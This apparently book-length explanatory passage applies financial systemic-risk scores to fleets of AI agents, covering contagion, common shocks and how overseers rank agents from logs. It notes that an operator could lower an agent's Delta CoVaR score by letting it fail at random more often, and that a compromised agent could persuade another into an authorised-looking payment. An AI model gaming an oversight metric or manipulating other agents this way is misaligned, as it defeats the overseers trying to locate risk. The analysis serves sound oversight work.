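Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, put common shocks and contagion into one mathematical framework. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper gives only their own views. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real fleet of agents.

In their model of a common shock, each agent makes errors of its own, and once in a while one event harms every agent. The agents' own errors cost 0.15 per agent on average, and the shock costs another 1 per agent with a probability of 3%, so the expected loss is 0.18. In a very large fleet the agents' own errors average out to 0.15 every time. The worst 5% of cases then consist of the 3% with the shock, which cost 1.15 per agent, and another 2% that cost 0.15. The expected shortfall is their average:

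(3 × 1.15 + 2 × 0.15) ÷ 5 = 0.75

Adding agents cannot lower this floor. In a simulation with 2,048 agents, the expected shortfall was 0.752. Without the shock, it would fall towards 0.15 as the number of agents grew.

Exposing fewer agents to the shock does lower the floor. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of releasing an update in stages, so that a flaw reaches only part of the fleet before anyone notices it. Whoever decides to update every agent on the same night therefore adds to the risk, even if they did not help write the update.

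For contagion, the important quantity is the branching ratio, the average number of other agents to which one compromised agent passes the problem. If each agent has links to 20 others and a 4% chance of passing on a compromise along each link, the ratio is 0.8, and an outbreak reaches about five agents on average, however large the fleet. If the ratio is above 1, an outbreak can reach a fraction S of the whole fleet, where

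S = 1 − exp(−branching ratio × S)

S is 31% at a ratio of 1.2, which is reached when the chance per link is 6%, and 80% at a ratio of 2. The agent where the outbreak started may be identical in all these cases. Whoever set the number of links and the permissions that let a compromise cross them caused most of the difference in harm.

Dividing the fleet into isolated groups, called segmentation, limits how far one outbreak can spread. At a ratio of 2, four equal groups reduce the largest outbreak from 80% of the fleet to 20%, and sixteen groups reduce it to 5%. These figures assume that the outbreak starts in one group. If an attacker can compromise an agent in every group, the outbreak can still reach 80% of the fleet.

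Nagaraj and Lee also consider agents that persuade one another. A compromised agent might send another agent a payment request that looks authorised, and the second agent then uses its own legitimate permissions to make the payment. If technical links contribute 0.8 to the branching ratio and persuasion contributes 0.4, the total is 1.2, and an outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet. Neither channel could cause an outbreak of that size alone, so testing only the technical links would miss the risk. Blocking either channel prevents the outbreak, so both have the same removal score.

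Adding 0.8 and 0.4 assumes that an agent persuaded by another can then spread the problem both ways. If it can only persuade others, an outbreak becomes large only when one of the two figures exceeds 1 by itself. Nagaraj and Lee think that persuaded agents with a shared workspace can usually spread the problem both ways, because the harmful act is often writing something that other agents read.

### Deference

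Agents may also copy one another even when none has been compromised. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, each agent adds a fraction λ of the other agents' average harm to its own. This multiplies the fleet's average harm by 1/(1 − λ), because each agent's response prompts further responses. With λ = 0.6, the multiplier is 2.5, and the floor rises from 0.75 to 1.875. If λ is constant and there is no common shock, copying raises a large fleet's average harm but doesn't make it more variable.

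The result changes if agents defer more when conditions are bad. Suppose the agents share no model, tool or data source, their errors are unrelated, and λ is 0.1 in normal conditions but 0.6 in the 3% of cases that are stressful. The fleet's average harm is then 0.15/0.9 = 0.167 in normal conditions and 0.15/0.4 = 0.375 under stress. Its expected shortfall is 0.292, against an overall average of 0.173. More varied models would not reduce this extra risk. It comes from the rules for how agents use one another's output, so the party to examine is whoever wrote those rules.

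Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that nobody has tested whether deference rises under stress. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed their own private information 61–97% of the time in a trading game, compared with 46–51% for human professionals. That suggests fairly low deference to begin with. But agents told to maximise profit started to follow the crowd when it was profitable, so an operator's instructions can change λ.

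The threshold also depends on the assumptions that links between agents are random, that each link passes on a compromise independently of the rest, and that agents respond in proportion to the average of the others. Real fleets probably have a few orchestrators with many links, which could move the threshold. A threshold near 1 is therefore a reason to look closely at a fleet's links, not a precise safety limit.

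### Telling the mechanisms apart

A common cause, contagion and deference can all make a fleet's total losses jump, and Nagaraj and Lee warn that totals alone are not enough to distinguish them. The order of events in a log is of limited help, because agents with the same flaw fail one after another if they meet the triggering input at different times, which looks the same as a failure spreading along a chain.

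Experiments are more informative. Suppose 40 of 100 agents failed in an incident, and the operator can replay it in a test system with the same inputs. If about 40 still fail when the agents cannot communicate, the cause is probably something they share. If only one fails, the problem probably spread from it to the others. The operator can then restore communication and replace the model in half of the agents. If only agents with the old model fail, the flaw belongs to that model. If agents with the new model also fail, either the new model has the same flaw or the failure can spread between models. Replaying the incident with only the new model, again without communication, would help to show which.

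## Why the scores rank the same members differently

An overseer who cannot run such experiments has to rely on scores calculated from past records. Two standard scores can rank the same two members in opposite order, even with perfect data.

Suppose a system's volatility is 10%. Member A has a volatility of 10% and a correlation of 0.8 with the system, while member B has a volatility of 30% and a correlation of 0.5. If all returns follow a normal distribution and average zero, the formulas that Löffler and Raupach derive become:

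- Delta CoVaR at the 1% level = 2.33 × correlation × system's volatility
- MES at the 5% level = 2.06 × correlation × member's volatility

| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Delta CoVaR | 18.6% | 11.6% |
| MES | 16.5% | 30.9% |

A looks more dangerous by Delta CoVaR, and B by MES. The different levels don't matter here, because changing the level multiplies every member's score by the same number.

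Delta CoVaR ranks members by their correlation with the system alone. The system's volatility is the same for all members, and each member's own volatility cancels out because Adrian and Brunnermeier define a member's distress by its own record. B's distress is a loss of 70%, three times A's 23%, but the system loses only 0.17 points for each point that B loses, compared with 0.8 for A, so A ranks higher. MES multiplies the system's average loss in its worst 5% of cases, which is 20.6%, by the member's beta. B ranks higher on MES because its beta is 1.5 and A's is 0.8.

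Benoit and colleagues show that the two scores agree only when the member with the higher correlation also has the higher product of correlation and volatility. B is three times as volatile as A and has a correlation of 0.5, so A would need a correlation of 1.5 to match B on MES, which is impossible because correlations cannot exceed 1.

Each ranking suits a different purpose. A is the better warning sign, because its returns account for 64% of the variance in the system's returns (0.8 squared), while B's account for only 25%. But if we allocate the system's losses by where they fall, B should get the larger share, because it loses almost twice as much as A for its size when the system does badly.

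SRISK can rank a third member first, so that A, B and C each top one list. Suppose C has a volatility of 8% and a correlation of 0.6, giving it a Delta CoVaR of 14.0% and an MES of 9.9%. C has liabilities of 950 and equity of 50, while A and B each have liabilities of 100 and equity of 20. If each member's equity fell by its MES in a crisis and it then needed capital of 8% of its assets, C would be about 35 short, while A and B would both have a surplus.

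### How much the lists differ in practice

Benoit and colleagues calculated all three scores for 94 large US financial firms on 2,767 days from 2000 to 2010. On 1,263 of those days, or 46%, no firm was in the top ten of all three. On average, the MES and Delta CoVaR top tens shared 4.3 firms, the MES and SRISK top tens shared 1.9, and the SRISK and Delta CoVaR top tens shared 1.0. Two random lists of ten from 94 firms would share about one, so SRISK and Delta CoVaR agreed no more than chance would predict. An overseer who inspected every firm on any of the three lists would have inspected 23 or 24 firms on an average day.

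Each score's ranking barely changed from day to day. Benoit and colleagues take this as evidence that the scores disagree because they really differ, not because any of them is unstable. This is only partly convincing, because estimates for consecutive days use nearly the same data, so an error in one day's ranking would probably persist the next day.

They also tested how much of each score one simpler quantity could explain. For each score, the table shows which of five candidates (market value, liabilities, leverage, beta and the firm's own VaR) explained the most variation in 2008 to 2010, and the average share it explained.

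| Score | Comparing firms on the same day | Following one firm over time |
|---|---|---|
| MES | Beta, 96% | VaR, 95% |
| SRISK | Liabilities, 83% | Market value, 61% |
| Delta CoVaR | Beta, 33% | VaR, 100% |

Benoit and colleagues conclude that one factor explains between 83% and 100% of the variation in the scores, and that the scores therefore miss much of what systemic risk involves. But the 100% is for one firm over time, whereas a ranking compares firms with one another. Across firms, all five quantities together explain only 44% of the variation in Delta CoVaR. So MES ranks firms largely by beta and SRISK ranks them largely by liabilities, but Delta CoVaR's ranking also depends on something else, which could be information or noise.

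The 100% results from the method. The quantile regression estimates one slope for the whole period, so only the distance between the firm's VaR and its median loss changes from day to day.

SRISK's ranking also reflects different firm characteristics at different times. Until early 2007, its top ten was almost exactly the ten most leveraged firms. In 2008, the overlap with leverage fell to 20%, while the overlap with beta rose to 60% in October. After the crisis, the list nearly matched the ten firms with the largest liabilities. An overseer who used SRISK throughout would have selected firms for different reasons in different years without changing the measure.

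Even a network-based score can rank members much as a simpler measure would. SIFIRank adapts the method Google used to rank web pages to a network of correlations between banks' shares. *Network, market, and book-based systemic risk rankings* (van de Leur, Lucas and Seeger, 2017) found that, for European banks, this was equivalent in practice to ranking each bank by its average correlation with the others.

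A score that restates a simpler quantity is not always flawed. If beta gives nearly the same ranking as MES, an overseer can use beta, which is easier to calculate and check. But it would be a mistake to treat agreement between MES and beta as two independent pieces of evidence.

### When a riskier member gets a lower score

Löffler and Raupach ask whether a bank that makes the system riskier also gets a higher score. They model 50 equal-sized banks. Each bank's return is its exposure to a common factor plus its own luck, and its idiosyncratic risk is the size of that luck.

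In one case, a bank with half the usual exposure to the common factor raises its idiosyncratic risk from 15% to 25% a year. The system becomes slightly more volatile, but the bank's Delta CoVaR falls by 30.4%. The score is proportional to the bank's covariance with the system (the correlation times both volatilities) divided by the bank's own volatility. Because the bank is only 2% of the system, the added risk raises the covariance by 4%, while the bank's own volatility rises by 49%. The new score is therefore 1.04 ÷ 1.49, or about 70%, of the old one.

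Adding idiosyncratic risk to a bank can lower its Delta CoVaR over a wide range. For a bank with average exposure that makes up a tenth of the system, Delta CoVaR keeps falling until idiosyncratic risk reaches 2.8 times the common risk. By the same arithmetic, the operator of an AI agent could lower the agent's score by letting it fail at random more often.

The effect might not show up at first, because the agent's random failures raise its VaR, and therefore its score, as long as the overseer keeps using the old slope. The score falls only when the overseer re-estimates the slope from the new data. Benoit and colleagues' suggestion that a bank reduce its own extreme losses to lower its Delta CoVaR also assumes a fixed slope, which is why it differs from Löffler and Raupach's finding that more risk can lower the measure.

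MES and beta both rise with idiosyncratic risk in the normal model. Under a more realistic model of share prices, in which extreme losses are more common, MES can also fall as that risk rises for banks with high exposure to the common factor. Beta can fall as a bank grows, even if the bank's growth makes the system riskier. In one example, a bank with three times the usual exposure grows from almost nothing to 29% of the system. The system's annual volatility rises from 20.2% to 32.2%, but the bank's beta falls by a full point because beta compares the bank with the system, and the bank is now a large part of the system.

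Contagion produces another reversal. Löffler and Raupach make one of the 50 banks infectious, so that when its own shock is among its worst 5% of outcomes, three quarters of that shock also hits every other bank.

| Score | Infectious bank | Infected bank |
|---|---|---|
| Delta CoVaR, 1% level | 2.08% | 2.80% |
| MES, 5% level | 3.10% | 2.94% |
| Beta | 1.04 | 1.00 |

Delta CoVaR is lower for the bank that spreads the harm than for the banks it infects. On the spreading bank's bad days, the system's losses are larger on average but fairly predictable, because usually either the shock has spread to every bank or the common factor has fallen for all of them. An infected bank's bad day may come from its own bad luck, which hardly affects the others, or from a shock that has hit them all. The system's losses therefore vary more on those days, and Delta CoVaR measures only how bad the worst 1%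 of them are.

The infected bank had the higher Delta CoVaR in all ten variations that Löffler and Raupach tried, including different thresholds for contagion and more extreme returns. As a bank in their model starts to infect others, its own Delta CoVaR at first stays the same while its competitors' scores rise. If regulators charged banks according to the score, the infectious bank would gain an advantage over the banks it harms, which could create a bad incentive.

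But it isn't obvious that the infectious bank should always have the higher score. Löffler and Raupach note that a regulator could make the system safer by making either one bank less infectious or the others more resilient, and the better choice depends on the costs. They also warn against choosing a score by counting how many of these problems it has, because some problems matter more than others and their own analysis ignores estimation error.

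### How far estimates of one score differ

That error can be large. *How reliable are systemic risk measures?* (Pasieczna-Dixit, 2025) estimated MES and Delta CoVaR for 47 European banks in 24 ways each. The variants used six months, one year or two years of past data, and weighted past days equally or gave recent ones more weight. They also differed in how common extreme returns were in the model and in whether it included correlations between individual banks or only each bank's correlation with the market.

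For each bank, Pasieczna-Dixit took the gap between the highest and lowest estimates as a percentage of the average estimate.

| Score | Average gap, 5% level | Average gap, 1% level |
|---|---|---|
| MES | 68% | 114% |
| Delta CoVaR | 85% | 185% |

By comparison, the infectious and infected banks' scores differ by about 5% for MES and 30% for Delta CoVaR. Differences that are clear in a model with perfect information could easily disappear in real estimates.

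Different estimates can still produce the same ranking, since a change of method could raise every bank's score together. To check whether the ranking changed, Pasieczna-Dixit sorted the banks into six equal groups, from least to most risky, under each variant. On 30 May 2018, the French bank Société Générale could be anywhere from the lowest group to the highest by Delta CoVaR, and in any group except the lowest by MES, depending on the variant. Even among variants with the same type of distribution and treatment of correlations, each score could place the bank in any of four groups.

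These figures probably overstate the error, because they compare the most extreme of 24 variants, some of which are less sensible than others. The length of the history usually mattered most, and a bank that was risky two years ago but has been calm for six months really does look different over the two periods. The simulation also adds noise, since Delta CoVaR at the 1% level depends on roughly the two worst of 200 simulated outcomes.

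One remedy is to rank members only where the difference between them is clear. *Too-systemic-to-fail* (Armanious, 2024) adds a formal test for this to Delta CoVaR, MES and SRISK to rank financial sectors and countries in the eurozone. The test checks whether one member's whole distribution of scores lies above another's. An overseer could use it to leave close cases tied, but would also need to try several lengths of history, because the test would not show whether a different length would reverse the order.

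### Evidence that the rankings agree

Some studies find more agreement. *Analysing Systemic Risk in the Chinese Banking System* (Huang, de Haan and Scholtens, 2019) compared four scores for 16 Chinese banks from 2007 to 2014. Each score captured a different aspect of risk, but the rankings were significantly correlated.

This is evidence of overlap, but it is weaker than it may sound. With 16 banks, a rank correlation of about 0.5 is statistically significant, yet at that level the two scores still rank roughly one pair of banks in three in opposite orders. Huang and colleagues also left out SRISK because it was zero for every bank from 2007 to 2010. In the US data, SRISK agreed least with the other scores.

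Agreement between the scores also depends on market conditions. *On the ranking consistency of systemic risk measures* (Abendschein and Grundke, 2022) found that different scores ranked banks slightly more alike when markets were volatile. Agreement was more closely associated with economy-wide conditions, such as unemployment, than with features of individual banks. A comparison made during a crisis may therefore overstate how well the scores agree in normal times.

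The best defence of the scores is that they measure different things, so we shouldn't expect them to agree. International bank regulators choose which banks need extra capital partly by estimating how much the whole system would lose if a given bank failed. Busch (2021) considers Delta CoVaR the closest match to that estimate among the most widely used scores based on market data. MES is better for identifying which banks lose most in a crisis, and SRISK for identifying which will run out of capital.

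This explains A and B well, but it doesn't explain why Société Générale moves between groups on a single score. It also doesn't make Delta CoVaR a reliable answer to the regulators' question, because the score measures co-movement, not cause. A bank that makes the system riskier by adding random losses should not score lower on that question.

### Reading disagreement between scores for AI agents

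Suppose an overseer calculates the scores from the error rates of agents that share a database. Agent A makes few requests, but its error rate rises a little whenever the database slows down. Agent B retries aggressively, and its error rate swings widely, sometimes because of the database and sometimes because of its own faults. These agents could easily have the same correlations and volatilities as members A and B, which would give agent A the higher Delta CoVaR and agent B the higher MES.

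Averaging the two rankings would produce a useless tie, so it is better to look at the correlation and the volatility separately. A's high correlation makes its error rate a good alarm for the database, while B's high volatility is a reason to look at what happens when B fails. Neither score shows cause, so the operator would still have to rerun the workload with each agent replaced.

Before investigating a disagreement, the overseer should check that it is stable. If A and B swap ranks when the history covers two months instead of one, their order means little. A longer history is not always better, because it may include a change of model.

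| Pattern | Likely reason | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| High Delta CoVaR, low MES | Small swings that closely follow the system's | Whether replacing the agent changes how the system does |
| High MES, low Delta CoVaR | Large swings, many of them unrelated to the system | Whether other agents caused its losses, and whether its own faults hide a link to the system |
| High SRISK only | Large commitments and thin reserves | The operator's finances, or spare capacity if that is the buffer |
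| Falling Delta CoVaR, rising error rate | More random failures | The agent's covariance with the system, which random failures should not reduce |

Agreement between the scores also needs checking, because Delta CoVaR, MES and beta all depend on the same covariance.

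## How the scores did in financial crises

When scores disagree, nobody can check directly which one was right in past crises, because no record shows how much a bank contributed to a crisis. Measuring Lehman Brothers' contribution to the 2008 crisis, for example, would require knowing how 2008 would have gone without Lehman, which nobody can observe. This is the missing benchmark that Benoit and colleagues pointed out.

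Researchers therefore compare the scores with observable outcomes, mainly how far a bank's shares fell in a crisis, how volatile they were, and whether the bank failed. These outcomes show how fragile a bank was, not how it affected others. In the jammed queue, a score would do well on such a test if it ranked the hospital-delivery agent above the bookkeeping agent, even though the bookkeeping agent contributed more to the jam.

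The test also suits some scores better than others. MES estimates a member's own loss when the system does badly, so the member's later loss is a reasonable check on it. Delta CoVaR concerns the system's loss, so it could estimate that accurately and still be poor at predicting which banks fail.

### A test on US firms since 1927

Acharya and colleagues ran the longest test, using scores for US financial firms from 1927 to 2023. Two of the three authors were testing scores they had helped devise: MES and SRISK for Viral Acharya, and Delta CoVaR for Markus Brunnermeier. A revised version of the paper, published in August 2025, extends the data back to 1895.

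They first dated periods of stress using credit spreads (the extra interest that riskier companies pay to borrow) and histories of crises. Each period runs from the spread's lowest point to its highest, which for the global financial crisis means May 2007 to November 2008. They then scored every firm using only data from before each period, and checked whether firms with higher scores had more volatile shares and lower returns during that period, after adjusting for firm size.

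The scores were informative on the whole, especially among banks, but they left most of the differences between firms unexplained. In the revised version of their paper, Acharya and colleagues found that marginal expected shortfall (MES) and firm size together explained 5.5% of the differences in volatility among firms in one period of stress, and less than 1% of the differences in returns. Even the best combinations of market and accounting measures explained only about 9% and 2%, respectively.

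The scores did better in severe crises. In the Great Depression and the crisis of 2007–2008, a Delta CoVaR one percentage point higher was associated with volatility almost 3 points higher. In milder periods the difference was 0.14 points, too small to distinguish from zero. This is encouraging for an overseer who mostly cares about disasters, but the evidence comes from only two.

One of their results comes closer to measuring harm to others, because borrowers suffer when a bank cuts its lending. During stress, banks with a Delta CoVaR one point higher had loan growth 1.14 points a quarter lower. Delta CoVaR predicted loan growth better than the other scores did, as one would hope of a measure of contribution. But it explained less than 1% of the variation in loan growth, and weak banks may cut lending because their customers are in trouble.

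The start dates also give the test an advantage that no overseer has, because nobody knows that a credit spread has reached its lowest point until it has risen again. The revised version makes clear that its question is which firms will suffer once stress begins, not when the stress will begin.

### How much the scores add to leverage

Acharya and colleagues also tried to predict bank failures. Of 1,131 listed banking institutions between 1959 and 2023, 51 failed, meaning that the parent company or one of its banks collapsed or needed help from the federal deposit insurer. The last three were Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank.

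The predictors were compared by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen quarterly record from a bank that failed within the following year as riskier than one from a bank that did not. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| SRISK divided by the market value of equity | 0.911 |
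| Market leverage (assets divided by the market value of equity) | 0.887 |
| Market leverage and MES in one fitted model | 0.880 |
| Book equity (equity in the bank's accounts) divided by assets | 0.815 |
| Exposure Delta CoVaR | 0.676 |
| MES | 0.647 |
| Delta CoVaR | 0.571 |

The predictors that include the bank's capital did much better than those that measure only how its shares move with others. SRISK came first, but most of its success probably comes from leverage. Dividing the SRISK formula by equity gives:

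SRISK ÷ equity = 0.08 × (leverage − 1) − 0.92 × (1 − LRMES)

Raising leverage from 10 to 20 adds 0.8 to this figure. Raising LRMES, the share of its value a bank would lose in a crisis, from 40% to 60% adds only 0.18. A bank's rank therefore depends mostly on its leverage, which anyone can calculate without simulating a crisis.

SRISK's gain over leverage is small but not trivial. In 1,000 random pairs, SRISK would put 89 in the wrong order, compared with 113 for leverage. With only 51 failures, some of that gap could be luck. The gain is also hard to attribute to co-movement with the market, because adding MES to leverage in a fitted model lowered the AUC slightly.

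Acharya and colleagues read the results more favourably, concluding that the scores pass the test and should be a crucial tool for supervisors, partly because accounting ratios made banks look well capitalised before 2008, while market prices adjust faster. They also added the scores to an existing model that predicts bank failure from credit conditions and a bank's profits, funding and growth. MES raised that model's AUC from 0.841 to 0.885, more than leverage did, so co-movement seems to contain some information that those variables lack. But the ratio of book equity to assets, an ordinary accounting figure, raised it to 0.892.

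In the revised version, Acharya and colleagues found that SRISK was the best single predictor one year ahead, with an AUC of 0.910, against 0.846 for the accounting model. The accounting model was better three and five years ahead. Combining market and accounting measures beat either alone at every horizon, although the reported figures are for the best of several combinations. It seems reasonable for an overseer to look at leverage first and use the scores as a check.

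Even an AUC of 0.91 would produce many false alarms, because failure is rare. Only about six in 1,000 of the quarterly records come from a bank within a year of failing. If a cutoff caught five of those six and wrongly flagged 10% of the other banks, the overseer would have to inspect 104 banks out of every 1,000, and 99 of them would survive the year. That many false alarms may be acceptable when the scores are used to choose banks for inspection, but not when they are used to decide punishment.

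The test also gives every bank failure the same weight, whether it threatened the whole system or only the bank's shareholders. So a score could get a high AUC by identifying weak banks whose collapse would harm few people.

### When the scores rose

Acharya and colleagues followed the failing banks over their last ten years. Delta CoVaR, its exposure version and MES began to rise six to eight quarters before a bank's last report, but by less than one standard deviation. SRISK relative to equity gave a stronger but later signal. It rose by almost two standard deviations, but was clearly above its starting level only in the last three quarters.

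The timing was worse for the system as a whole, so a rise in the average score is not a dependable warning of stress. Before 1959, the average Delta CoVaR was 3.55% three years before a period of stress, 3.44% one year before, and 3.82% during it. Acharya and colleagues attribute this pattern mainly to the Great Depression, when the scores rose during the three bad years but not before them. After 1959, scores were slightly higher before stress than during it.

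Part of the reason is that firms look safer in calm markets. Their bad weeks are closer to their normal ones, which lowers their Delta CoVaR even if they are using the calm to borrow more. In data going back to 1895, Delta CoVaR was lowest just before the Great Depression. The scores also respond slowly because they need a long history of returns. In ten years of weekly returns, a terrible quarter supplies only 13 of 520 observations.

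Older data support the same distinction between ranking and timing. Brownlees, Chabot and colleagues (2020), in *Back to the future*, collected share prices and balance sheets for New York banks before 1933, when the United States had no federal deposit insurance. They found that CoVaR and SRISK helped identify the important banks up to six months before a panic, beyond what standard risk measures showed. The system-wide totals were only somewhat effective at predicting the panics. The study covered eight panics, which is a small sample statistically, though large for this field.

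### The crisis of 2007–2008

SRISK's best result was identifying firms that later got into trouble. Brownlees and Engle report that, as early as the first quarter of 2005, it placed Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers among the top contributors. In 2008 the US government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge mortgage companies. Bear Stearns was sold in a rescue, Lehman went bankrupt, and Morgan Stanley survived with public support.

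That result is impressive, but leverage again explains much of it. Benoit and colleagues found that the two rankings overlapped before the crisis, so a supervisor who ranked firms by leverage alone would have listed mostly the same firms. The list also did not show when a firm would fail. A firm that failed in 2008 could have ranked high since 2005.

The insurer AIG is a harder case for MES, which made it look far safer than Bear Stearns because AIG's shares fell much less on the market's bad days in the year to June 2007. But the danger lay in the protection that AIG had sold to banks. A share price reflects what the firm's owners expect to lose, not what its customers would lose if it could not pay them.

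System-wide SRISK peaked during the crisis, too late to be a warning. Average SRISK was negative in the late 1990s and early 2000s, meaning that firms had capital to spare. Acharya and colleagues put the peak of the system-wide total at 120% of the financial sector's market value. Falling share prices alone push this ratio up, because they reduce both each firm's capital and the market value that the total is divided by.

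### March 2020

At the start of the pandemic, between December 2019 and March 2020, credit spreads rose by 2.37 percentage points, the second-largest rise in any period of stress since 1959, and US financial shares fell by 18%. The average MES had been at its highest in the years between the European debt crisis of 2011 and the pandemic. This was not much of a warning, because the score had been high for years and was unrelated to the virus.

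Acharya and colleagues report only averages for this episode, so their results do not show which firms' scores were accurate. MES could still have been useful, because it estimates which firms lose when the market falls, whatever the cause. It would have been misleading as a measure of contribution, because the shock came from outside finance. Any rule that divided the whole loss among banks would have blamed them for losses the pandemic caused. At most, a bank could be responsible for making the loss worse, for instance by holding too little capital.

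### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on March 10, 2023. It was the 16th largest bank in the United States, with $208 billion in assets, and was not on any global list of systemically important banks. That day, Daniel (2023), in *SVB's collapse could lead to 'contagion' among regional banks*, reported that experts expected trouble for similar banks but no risk to the entire financial system. Two days later, US authorities invoked the systemic-risk exception, which lets them protect even uninsured depositors when a bank's failure threatens the wider system.

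The rescue doesn't prove that the experts were wrong, because the authorities acted on a forecast and nobody observed what would have happened otherwise. But Signature Bank and First Republic also suffered runs and failed, and shares in regional banks fell sharply, so a list that left SVB out entirely was incomplete.

Some official data did make SVB stand out. Donohue, Feierstein and Crane (2023), in *The Fall of Silicon Valley Bank*, compared its published indicators of systemic risk with those of other US banks of similar size. They found that SVB's overall score was much higher than its peers', mainly because of its short-term wholesale funding, which can be withdrawn quickly. SVB had several times as much of this funding as its peers, although its risk-weighted assets were only about 75% of the group's average. The rule that assigned banks to this group used only total assets, so the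 high score did not move SVB into a stricter group.

*Failure of SVB Oversight* (Rosengren and Comati, 2026) traces the underlying problem back more than a decade. SVB took large deposits from start-up companies, mostly above the insurance limit. At the end of 2022, 93.8% of its deposits were uninsured. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. This strategy was very profitable while rates stayed low.

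Most of the usual warning systems reacted to losses rather than to the risks that led to them. Supervisors rated SVB's liquidity as strong through 2021 and first gave the bank an overall rating below satisfactory in August 2022, seven months before it failed. Credit ratings barely moved. Two standard models of default risk also did poorly because they relied heavily on accounting values. SVB had moved many bonds into a category that it could report at cost, so the losses from their falling market value appeared in a footnote and did not reduce its reported capital.

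Share prices did somewhat better. SVB's shares peaked in November 2021 and then fell steeply. Rosengren and Comati found that the shares' sensitivity to an index of mostly technology shares roughly doubled after July 2020, from 0.25 to 0.54, while their sensitivity to an index of bank shares hardly changed, from 1.20 to 1.13. SVB was becoming more like its customers. Delta CoVaR would probably have registered little of this change, because it measures a firm's link to the financial sector.

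SRISK had a different weakness. It assumes a 40% fall in the stock market, according to V-Lab's *Systemic Risk Welcome Page*, but the US market rose by 2.5% between January and May 2023. The formula also treats all liabilities alike, so a dollar of insured deposits counts the same as a dollar that may be withdrawn tomorrow. A bank can run out of cash without a stock market crash, and depositors at large banks now leave much faster than in earlier runs, as a chapter from the Hoover Institution points out.

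The right indicators are easy to pick after a crisis. At the end of 2022, one US bank had a larger share of uninsured deposits than SVB, and another had a larger share of its assets in bonds reported at cost. SVB was second on both measures, and the combination made it so vulnerable. An overseer who ranked banks by either measure alone would have started with one that did not fail.

It is also unclear how much of the damage to other banks SVB caused. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of bonds across the banking system (a common shock), and SVB's failure then frightened depositors at other banks (contagion). Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that scores based on co-movement cannot easily separate the two effects. If SVB had survived that week, another bank with the same weaknesses might have started the run.

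### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse collapsed in the same month, even though regulators had identified it in 2022 as one of 30 systemically important institutions, according to the Economics Observatory. Its rival UBS took it over in an emergency deal on March 19, 2023.

Credit Suisse's official ratios looked healthy almost to the end. *Credit Suisse cannot be allowed to fail* (Euromoney, 2023) gives a core capital ratio of 14.1% at the end of 2022. On March 14, 2023, five days before the takeover, the bank reported holding 150% of the liquid assets that the rules required. *Banking Turmoil and Regulatory Reform* (Acharya, Carletti and colleagues, 2024) describes that spring's turmoil as the first major challenge for Basel III, the international bank rules written after 2008. It blames weaknesses in regulation, accounting and supervision for the failure of banks that had been deemed solvent.

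A market-based score should have indicated more risk. By late 2022, investors valued Credit Suisse at a fraction of the equity in its accounts. For example, a bank with liabilities of 500, equity of 45 in its accounts and a market value of 10 has leverage of about 12 by the accounts and 51 by the market, so its SRISK would be high for its size. The advantage of using prices is that they would have identified a weak bank, though not the week in which depositors would withdraw their money.

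The score also would not have explained why Credit Suisse failed, because a simulation of a falling stock market does not include customers losing trust in a bank. FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis*, by the Swiss financial supervisor, describes repeated scandals that damaged confidence in Credit Suisse, especially from 2018. According to The Swiss Times' *SNB* (2023), the Swiss National Bank concluded that misconduct and poor risk management had ruined Credit Suisse's reputation, and that the cause was not the kind of economic shock assumed in the central bank's stress scenarios.

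### Which of these failures AI agents would repeat

The scores failed in three ways in these episodes. A score can pick out the wrong member, as MES did when it made AIG look safe. Its warning can come late, as with the system-wide averages in the Great Depression. Or the harm can spread through something the score's data don't cover, as with SVB's run-prone deposits and Credit Suisse's reputation. Scores for AI agents are vulnerable to all three kinds of failure, though to different degrees.

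Picking the wrong member is the most avoidable error, because an operator can build the benchmark that finance lacks. It could replay twenty recorded incidents in a test system, replacing agents one at a time and then in small groups, since some agents can stand in for one another. The results would show which replacements prevented the most harm. The operator could then check how often a score that takes little compute to calculate from logs recorded before each incident had ranked those agents near the top. An operator that instead checked its scores against which agents crashed would have the same problem as the economists, who cannot run replays on banks.

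Late warning would probably be a bigger problem for agents than for banks. Bank scores began to rise more than a year before a typical failure, whereas the simulated queue jammed after 200 seconds of extra load. Those 200 seconds are less than 0.01% of a 30-day log, so a score calculated from the whole log would hardly change. A score calculated from a shorter log would react faster but produce more false alarms.

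The success of leverage suggests that it is better to measure, before anything goes wrong, how much strain the system could take. In the queue, even when every error rate was zero, anyone who read the clients' settings could have worked out that the clients might send 38 requests a second to a server that handles 10. Like leverage, that figure would not have shown when the failure would happen, but an engineer could have lowered the retry limit without knowing the date.

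Of these failures, the missing channel is the one most likely to recur with agents. Operators keep adding tools, shared files and new models, and logs from before a change don't show what can go wrong after it. Even if nothing changes, the agents may never have run into the condition that exposes their weakness. The 60 agents with the flawed retry rule would have normal logs until the triggering error first appeared, much as SVB's strategy looked excellent until interest rates rose. Operators can trigger the error on purpose in a test system, but only if someone thinks of it, and the Swiss National Bank's scenarios show how easily experienced people can prepare for a different crisis from the one that occurs.

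A partial remedy is to record each agent's model, tools and shared files, including those that have never failed, and what the agent does when one of them stops working. SVB's case suggests reading these records together rather than one at a time. Retrying without limit may be harmless, and so may relying on a single provider, but an agent that does both deserves inspection even before its error rate rises.

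## Finding which agents drove an event after it has happened

To find which agents drove an outage or a crash, people can investigate, a language model can read the logs, or the operator can re-run the event with some of the actions changed. Re-running gives the most direct evidence of cause, but it works only if the operator kept enough records to reproduce the event. Nobody could re-run the best-known crash among automated traders, and its causes are still disputed.

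### Investigation: the flash crash

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered almost all of them in the next fifteen. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent and returned to $39.51 within four minutes. No news could explain the fall. Many of the traders were computer programs reacting to one another, so the crash is a close precedent for emergent harm among AI agents.

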